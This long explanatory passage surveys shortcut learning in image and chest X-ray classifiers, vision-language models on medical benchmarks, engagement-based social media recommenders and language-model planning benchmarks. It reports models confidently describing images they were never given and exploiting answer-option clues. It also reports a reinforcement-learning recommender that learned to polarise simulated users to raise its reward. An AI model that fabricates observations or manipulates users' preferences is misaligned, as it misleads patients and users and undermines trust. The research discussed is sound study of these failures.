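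Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for images, relied on shape or texture. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22% of the time.

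Texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet. A network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of the images. Training reinforces any feature that lowers the loss, including texture. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time, so the reliance on texture came largely from the data.

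Elephant skin is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026), a study of medical images, uses the word for decision rules that succeed on benchmarks but fail in real conditions.

The texture result has not held up entirely. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the mixed pictures spread the texture across the whole background, which gave it an advantage, and that people answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. With the texture smoothed away, ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy. With the picture cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces shuffled, which destroys small shapes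 such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The network depended more on local shape than on texture. When trained with a modern recipe, the same network kept 62%, which narrowed the gap with people but did not close it.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

A classifier's shortcut can have worse consequences in medicine than in labelling pictures of cats. Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only about 1% of the others. They measured how well models detected pneumonia by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

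A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The first score is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one scores 0.861. The network could easily have used this rule, since another network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source.

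To test whether the difference in base rates caused the failure, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The stronger shortcut had raised the model's score on the usual test even though it performed worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital also did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital. Still, the controlled experiment is strong evidence that pooling data from different places can create a shortcut.

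*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a similar failure during the pandemic. Models that did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources as their training data lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospital systems. The researchers had expected training on images from a single region to help, but it did not prevent the problem.

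### General-purpose models on the same tests

General-purpose models that accept images can classify photographs from a written request. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on both the original ImageNet images and the new ones from 2019. The table shows their results alongside two from Recht and colleagues.

| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
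|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (specialist, 2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| Best original score in the 2019 study (specialist) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| Model Soups (later specialist) | 90.9% | 84.2% | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 71.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 75.8% | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 54.5% | 8.4 |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 47.0% | 8.9 |

The drop has shrunk, though not for every model. It shrank for a specialist model too, so breadth doesn't fully explain the change. Developers may also have trained on the new images, which have been public since 2019. GPT-4o lost about 15 points on artificially corrupted images and 10 on sketches. Corruption such as blur or noise is a milder test than an adversarial example, which an attacker adjusts to defeat a particular model.

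Some of the remaining gap between general-purpose models and specialists came from ImageNet's labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had people relabel 31,250 ImageNet pictures. About 38% of them showed objects from more than one class, and 4% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. For one photograph, ImageNet's only label was "sunglasses", while the new labels were T-shirt, sunglasses and bubble. GPT-4o answered "scuba diver", which matched neither set. With the new labels, and with pictures that fit no class counted as correct for every model, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76% to 82%, while the best specialist's stayed at 90%. On pictures whose single new label contradicted the old one, GPT-4o was right 38% of the time and that specialist 27%. Specialists had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling habits as well as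 its objects, which is also a kind of shortcut.

General-purpose models also don't always need a fixed list of classes to choose from. Kisel and colleagues let the models name the main object freely, then matched each answer to the nearest class. Some models did better this way than when they had to choose from all 1,000 names. Qwen3-VL scored 77% when naming freely and 71% with the list.

Medical imaging shows much less improvement. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Without them, GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, and from 87% to 83% on those from JAMA. Many of these questions describe the patient, so a good score without the image may just reflect medical knowledge. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175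 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. On these, GPT-5 scored 66% with the images and 38% without. Guessing would give 20%.

When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant answers from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell from 38% to 20%, so its success had depended on familiar combinations of options. With images, the same change raised its score to 91%. GPT-5 was using the images, but it was also using clues from the answer options, which no hospital would provide.

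In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of the test on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Across six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the researchers removed the images without telling them. These figures overstate the problem a little because they include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, a ratio of 71%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to 57%, which is still high for a test of vision.

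Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. It scored higher than the average radiologist and all the leading models they compared it with, without access to any X-rays. A high score on that benchmark therefore cannot show that a model reads X-rays, although the other models may do so.

A more informative comparison removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image, leaving about a quarter of the questions. Any of these models would score zero on the remainder if it ignored images and always gave the same answers. GPT-5.1 scored 67% on the remaining general academic questions, 41% on the medical ones and 15% on microscopy. It clearly uses images in general subjects, but there is little sign that it does so in microscopy. The remaining questions were probably harder than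 average, so these scores are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary use.

Better benchmarks are possible, but it is hard to remove every clue. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain scans, balances the answers and removes hints about where each scan came from. Answering its closed questions from the text alone, without the scans, still scores 49%, against 40% for chance. Clinicians who tried 100 of these questions also averaged 49%, which makes the benchmark hard to use for comparing models with doctors.

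General-purpose models also have a newer weakness, which is that they describe images they were never given. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images that they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from absent medical images leaned towards serious disease, including melanoma and heart attacks. If an upload fails in a hospital, the user may get a plausible diagnosis instead of an error message. Unlike the old classifier, which had no way to answer "none of these", a general-purpose model can decline to answer. GPT-4o often did so when Gu and colleagues removed the images, and it therefore got the lowest score of all, 3%. A benchmark that counts a refusal as a wrong answer gives developers a reason to train models not to decline.

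### The right label for the wrong reason

On one view, a network that labels pneumonia correctly because it has recognised the hospital does not have the concept of pneumonia. Its output depends on the hospital rather than the lungs, so it has learned something closer to "X-ray from Mount Sinai", and only the people reading the output connect that with an infection. Someone who has the concept knows that pneumonia can occur anywhere and that a metal token in the image has nothing to do with it. Lake and colleagues distinguish between having a model of the world, as this person does, and having learned a pattern, as the network has.

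A classifier could be accurate at new hospitals without having learned to recognise the disease itself. Zech and colleagues describe how a detector for collapsed lungs could instead learn to find the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. Because doctors everywhere use such tubes, the detector might pass tests at every hospital. It would still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who most need the diagnosis.

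The other answer is that people use cues too. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that takes a shortcut by inferring pneumonia from fever and a productive cough. A doctor would draw the same inference, and Zech and colleagues note that an X-ray without such symptoms is not enough for a diagnosis. Most people recognise gold by its colour and could mistake pyrite for it, yet nobody concludes that they lack the concept of gold. On this view, having a concept is a matter of degree, and a classifier that is reliable in its usual surroundings partly has one.

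The comparison with gold is incomplete, because a person fooled by pyrite knows that colour is only a sign of gold and will accept a chemist's correction, whereas a narrow classifier's output does not distinguish a sign from what it indicates. A general-purpose model can explain that a chest tube is a treatment, but it may still rely on the tube when it labels an X-ray. A single correct answer does not show whether the model relied on the tube or on evidence of the condition itself. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers with and without the image. A stronger test changes the image so that a different answer becomes correct.

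Gu and colleagues replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option the right answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%. They interpret the drop as a sign that the model had learned to pair certain pictures with certain answers, though they accept that some of the new pictures may have been harder to interpret. But a model that ignored the pictures would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero on the questions it had previously got right. GPT-5 followed the evidence about half the time, which is more than the hospital detector could do but too seldom for patients to rely on.

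## Recommendation: predicting what a person will choose

A recommender predicts how a particular person will respond to an item such as a film, a post or an advertisement. That response is a less stable target than whether a patient has pneumonia, which doesn't depend on a classifier's output. The recommender also influences the response, since people mostly choose among the items they see.

### From millions of posts to one feed

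On X, formerly Twitter, about 42 million daily users write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. To choose which posts to show, the platform first removes clearly illegal material and gathers a manageable set of candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows. A model then predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. The platform ranks the candidates by these predictions, adds advertisements and records what the user does as data for the next round of training.

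The ranking usually combines several predictions into one score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

P(like) is the predicted probability that the person will like the post, and so on. The weights reflect how much the platform values each action. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's April 2023 version predicted ten kinds of engagement, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

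Suppose a ranking score counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 27. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores about 0.23, so it ranks lower even though the person is twice as likely to like it.

### Learning tastes from a table of ratings

Matrix factorisation is one of the simplest ways to predict a response. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called hidden factors, and predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. With two factors,

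predicted rating = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the user and v₁ and v₂ to the item. The table shows two people's ratings of three films out of five, with the factors in brackets.

| | Film A (2, 0) | Film B (0, 2) | Film C (0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | Not seen |

Ben's predicted rating for film C is (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 2) = 4.5, so the system would recommend it to him.

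As with the bank's fraud detector, training sets these numbers, in this case by reducing the squared error on the known ratings. Someone looking at the results might decide that the first factor roughly matches suspense and the second humour, but the model contains no such labels. Five ratings are far too few to determine ten numbers, so other factors could fit this table perfectly and predict any rating at all for Ben. A real system has millions of ratings, so each person's factors have to fit their ratings of many films, and each film's factors have to fit ratings from many people. Engineers usually also penalise large factors.

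Suppose Ben watches film C and rates it 3, 1.5 below the prediction. With a step size of 0.1, training changes his factors by 0.1 × (−1.5) × the film's factors, to (0.925, 1.7). It changes the film's factors in the same way, using Ben's old factors, to (0.35, 1.7). The prediction for Ben drops to about 3.2. Predictions for other people who haven't seen film C change too, because they use the same film factors.

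### What clicks leave out

Few people rate what they see, so platforms rely mostly on clicks and other engagement. A recommender might also track what people say they want, what they would endorse on reflection, and what is good for them.

All four can differ for a single post. Suppose Ana clicks on an angry political post at midnight. In a survey, she would say that she doesn't want posts like it. After thinking it over, she might decide that she does want to hear from the other party, but in a calmer tone. Whether reading the post was good for her also depends on what she learned from it and how she slept.

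More click data would not solve this problem. If two people click on the same posts, one with pleasure and the other with regret, a model trained only on clicks will give them the same feed. Relying on clicks also favours some kinds of content. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that people were much more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that whether a post mentioned opponents predicted sharing better than emotional language did.

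There is still a reasonable case for relying on behaviour. Economists often trust choices more than statements, because people may not do what they say in surveys, and may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Survey answers are also scarce, but platforms find them useful. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and that ranking by the predicted answers can improve user retention.

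Knowing exactly what people want would not settle what is good for them, and what is good for them isn't a single quantity either. A 2024 experiment, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, found both a benefit and a harm from using the site.

### Engagement compared with stated wishes

Milli and colleagues tested how far what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each, the first ten from Twitter's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They were not assigned a feed to use over time, so the audit shows which tweets the algorithm selected and how people reacted to each, but not how months of using it would affect them.

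The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings usually vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. People felt worse about the opposing side after reading them, by 0.17 SD. Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted to see its political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18 SD). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to what they wanted from political tweets.

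Ranking by stated wishes had the drawback of showing people fewer tweets from the other side. This was the main reason the feeds became less angry and less partisan when Milli and colleagues rebuilt them from the tweets people said they wanted. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Each new feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might do better.

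Epstein and colleagues made a similar comparison with people's values. In September and October 2024 they asked 715 American users of X which basic values they held, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched people's own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with people's own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

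The kind of engagement seems to matter. Likes and reposts matched people's values, while replies did so barely or not at all, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a cycle in which Democrats in particular reply to posts they dislike, and the heavy weight on replies then brings them more such posts. They did not test this causally, and only 149 participants supplied the labelled engagement data.

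### How recommendations shape their own data

This suggested cycle is one kind of feedback loop. A simpler kind can arise from gaps in the data alone. Suppose two videos each appeal to 15% of viewers, and the platform shows each to 20 people. By luck, video A gets four clicks and video B gets two, so their estimated click rates are 20% and 10%. A system that always shows the video with the higher estimate now shows only A. A's estimate settles at about 15%, which is still above 10%, so the system never shows B again and never corrects its estimate. The usual remedy is to show some items at random, though this loses a few clicks.

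A recommender can also create feedback by changing how people behave, and so cause its own distribution shift. Someone who keeps seeing an account in their feed may start to follow it, which then affects later feeds and later training data. Writers may produce more of what the algorithm promotes.

### Experiments on real feeds

To find out whether a feed changes people's attitudes, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen people, because audits cannot show this. Academics did so with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. The main concern was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

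Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their polarisation had not changed significantly.

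Three related experiments found no effect on polarisation either:

- **Fewer like-minded sources.** Researchers cut posts from these sources by a third for more than 23,000 Facebook users. People saw less uncivil language and spent as long on the site, Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports. The published paper is *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*.
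- **No reshared posts.** About 23,000 Facebook users went without them for three months and saw far less political news, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).
- **No political advertisements.** *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* drew on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no such advertisements for six weeks. Political knowledge and turnout did not change detectably.

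Four null results from such large samples are good evidence that these changes did not quickly make people more or less hostile, but weaker evidence about the feeds' earlier influence. Facebook made temporary emergency changes after the election that reduced misinformation, and *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises Guess and colleagues for not accounting for them. The criticism affects their findings about untrustworthy content more than those about polarisation. Facebook's algorithm has also changed since. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% over that period, while reactions to other pages rose.

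Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a possible explanation for the null results. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

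Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions. For example, 25% of people who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no significant effect on these opinions, and neither change affected polarisation or party allegiance.

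People who switched to the algorithm had followed more conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. If early exposure changes whom people follow, turning the algorithm off later won't undo that change, so finding no effect from turning it off doesn't show that the algorithm never had one. This explanation is uncertain because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

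Polarisation does change a little when researchers design the ranking themselves. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used software outside the platform's control to move hostile political posts up or down people's X feeds for ten days. Northeastern Global News reports that people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points cooler.

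*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. It compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts that might reduce hostility, and another added news from reliable sources. On average across the five, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day.

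Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly, and people reported slightly worse experiences. The ranking that added news was meant to improve news knowledge but didn't. It reduced polarisation but made experiences worse. The effect on polarisation was only just statistically significant, but the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, so a platform-wide change might have a larger effect.

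### Does a recommender plan?

A recommender that ranks posts by the chance of a click does not plan in the ordinary sense of finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. It scores each item separately and ignores what the person will want tomorrow. Reinforcement learning can remove this limit. Zou, Xia and colleagues (2019) were already working on it in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*. A common method, Q-learning, estimates

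Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the user's current state, a is the item shown and r is the immediate reward, such as a click. The state afterwards is s′, and the maximum is over the items a′ that the system could show next. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

Because s′ can include changed tastes, a system may increase its total reward by changing them. Suppose a person clicks on 30% of mixed political posts. They click on 20% of strongly partisan posts at first, but on 50% after seeing five of them. A system that maximises the next click always shows mixed posts and gets an average of six clicks from 20 posts. Showing only partisan posts gets an average of one click from the first five and 7.5 from the other 15, or 8.5 in total. A system trained to maximise the total would therefore favour partisan posts, even though nobody asked it to change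 the person's opinions.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) found that a Q-learning system consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, because later recommendations that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably. The result shows that this incentive exists if recommendations can shift opinions as the simulation assumes, but not how easily real people's opinions shift. Changing how the reward is defined may not remove the incentive. *PrefRec* (2022) learns its reward from comparisons between users' past behaviour, so engineers don't have to write one, but it still aims for long-term engagement, and changing users' tastes could still increase the reward.

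The field evidence supports only part of this account. Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's algorithm could change people's opinions and which accounts they follow. They did not compare different objectives, so their experiment cannot show that the algorithm promoted certain posts because they would change users in ways that increased later engagement. The cycle of replies that Epstein and colleagues propose would not require planning. A direct test would give similar users two versions of a recommender, one trained on the next click and one on long-term engagement, and measure how much their preferences changed under each.

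Even a next-click system can come to serve longer-term goals, because platforms test new ranking algorithms and look for those that keep users coming back. If changing people's tastes keeps them coming back, the tests will favour algorithms that change tastes, even when those algorithms predict only the next click. Whether a Q-learning recommender plans depends on the definition of planning. Its estimates take later steps into account, but in use it can pick the item with the highest estimate without searching through sequences of recommendations.

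### Recommenders built on language models

A generative recommender predicts a person's next choice much as a language model predicts the next word. It gives each item a short code, called a semantic ID, and similar items usually have similar codes. A person's history becomes a sequence of codes, and the model generates the next one. This can replace the separate stages of gathering and ranking candidates.

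*PushDualGen* (2026) describes such a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, for choosing which videos to promote in phone notifications. One language model turns videos into codes, and a smaller one generates both the code of a video to recommend and the wording of the notification. Kuaishou compared it with its existing multi-stage system in a 14-day test covering about 150 million users. The system may capture far more about a video than matrix factorisation does, but it is still trained each day on records of which notifications people clicked.

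Language models are also expensive to run for every recommendation. *S-GRec* (2026) uses one only during training, to judge how well candidate recommendations suit a user, and ties each update to business rewards. In a live test on 5% of the advertising traffic in WeChat Channels, another Chinese video service, the method improved revenue and user satisfaction.

Gains from these projects do not always come from the language model. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) reports that the software company Autodesk split its website's visitors evenly between hand-written rules and a learned recommender, and the recommender did better. Features derived from a language model had done well in offline tests but were not yet part of the live comparison. The live result is therefore evidence for learning from visitors' behaviour, which recommenders did long before language models.

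Language models have a clearer advantage with new items. Matrix factorisation has no data on a film that nobody has rated, whereas a language model can use the film's description. People could also tell such a system in ordinary words that they want fewer political arguments and more gardening. But if the platform still trained the system on clicks, an argument that drew enough replies could outrank the gardening.

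## Planning: finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal

A recommender can choose items one at a time without planning a sequence of actions towards a goal. In its slides, DARPA described such planning as beyond the abilities of systems that learn from examples. This claim is unusually easy to test because a program can carry out a proposed plan step by step and check whether it reaches the goal.

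### A planning task solved by hand

A planning domain consists of relations that can hold between objects, such as one block being on another, and of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A planning task adds a set of objects, an initial state s₀ and a goal g. In the notation of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, γ(s, a) is the state that results from taking action a in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions in which every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, every step gives

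s_(t+1) = γ(s_t, a_t)

and g is true in the last state. Researchers usually write domains and tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that planning programs can read.

Blocksworld, the most common test domain, has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Lift x from the table | x is on the table, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
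| Lift x off y | x is on y, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, nothing is on y |
| Put x on the table | The hand holds x | x is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Put x on y | The hand holds x, nothing is on y | x is on y, the hand is empty |

Suppose block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Taking the two parts of the goal one at a time fails. If A goes onto B first, nobody can lift B without taking A off again. If B goes onto C first, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. The shortest plan has six actions:

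1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Lift B from the table.
4. Put B on C.
5. Lift A from the table.
6. Put A on B.

### How classical planners search

A simple program could find this plan by breadth-first search. It lists every state it can reach in one action (two here, since only C and B are free to lift), then every state it can reach in two, and so on until it reaches the goal. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, five in 501 and ten in about 59 million. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), breadth-first search with a fixed search limit solved only 63% of the Blocksworld tasks, though none had more than eight blocks.

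Classical planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and explore the most promising states first. One common method is to assume that actions never make anything false. In the example, getting A onto B then takes three actions (lift C, lift A, put A on B) and getting B onto C takes two. The estimate is 5, one less than the true 6, because it leaves out putting C down. In the simplified task, the hand still counts as empty while it holds C. Debnath and colleagues found that this crude estimate ranked tasks in almost the same order as the true length of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93 across three domains. Planners also base estimates on landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as nothing being on A. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the widely used planner Fast Downward combined both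 kinds of estimate.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, though even a complete planner can run out of time or memory. Optimal planning means finding a shortest plan, or one that uses the least time, money or other resource, while satisficing planning accepts any valid plan. In the block task, a valid plan with an unnecessary step, such as lifting C and putting it back down, would be acceptable in satisficing planning but would not be optimal. Breadth-first search always finds a shortest plan. Greedy search with a heuristic is usually much faster but does not guarantee one.

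### The evidence that language models could not plan

Early claims that language models could plan rested mostly on common-sense tasks. Valmeekam (2022) argued in *PlanBench* that such tasks make it hard to tell planning from retrieving facts about the world, and offered a benchmark based on domains from planning competitions. A follow-up study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), argued that models could be expected to fail at planning because their main strength is finding patterns rather than simulating a model of the world.

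In the most telling test, Valmeekam and his colleagues at Arizona State University replaced the names of actions and relations in the tasks with unrelated ones and left the logic unchanged. A classical planner solves both versions equally well, so any drop in a model's score must come from the change in wording. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results on 600 small Blocksworld tasks in September 2024, a week after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

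| Version of the 600 tasks | Best earlier model | o1-preview | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 62.6% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Unrelated names | 4.3% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Random strings | 0% | 37.3% | 100% |

Before o1, obfuscating the tasks reduced models' scores almost to zero. Even when the researchers gave GPT-4 a key for translating the strange names back into ordinary ones, it solved only 10% of them. The effect was smaller in a later experiment by Debnath and colleagues, who renamed a growing share of the symbols in the same 40 tasks. The score of Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, fell from 67.5% to 40%.

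o1-preview was a large step forward, but it was unreliable. On 110 tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and ordinary names, it solved 23.6%. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 of the small tasks impossible, it said so in 27 cases and wrote out a full, necessarily wrong plan in 54. It also cost $42 per 100 tasks, compared with less than $2 for earlier models, while Fast Downward needed about a quarter of a second per task on a personal computer.

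*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, raised similar doubts about newer reasoning models by testing them on increasingly complex puzzles. Critics disputed both its conclusion and its design. The Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one, shows why. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves, so 6 disks need 63 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. A model that has to write out every move can fail on a large puzzle because its answer is too long or because it makes one error in thousands of steps, even if it can state the method, which fits in a few lines. Asking for a program that generates the moves would test whether the model can produce the method. The Apple researchers can still reply that following a known procedure without errors is part of planning,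 and that an ordinary program does it easily.

Later results show partial success. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) read influential papers as showing that language models cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with more than six disks. They tested GPT-5-mini on puzzles of increasing size, and it solved 73% without help from a planner.

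### Language models against competition planners

PlanBench's small tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models' progress. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduced a much harder test, and the 2026 version of the study includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test has 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and plans could exceed 1,000 steps.

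Each model received the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it could not write a search program and run it. The program VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners tried the same tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The best was Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's satisficing track.

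The table gives the number of tasks solved. For the language models, the second number is for obfuscated versions with random strings as names.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 |
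| Miconic: run a lift | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 |
| Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes into place | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners, tighten nuts | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 |
| **Total out of 360** | **234** | **245 / 231** | **205 / 152** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is close to a draw, since it is based on single attempts. The lead came from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. Gemini was well behind in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Choosing the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any single model or planner did. Still, matching specialised programs is a large improvement on earlier models. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names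 and none when the names were random strings.

The models still depend on familiar words, but less than before. When tasks were obfuscated, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer of them, DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, about two fifths fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or word fragments).

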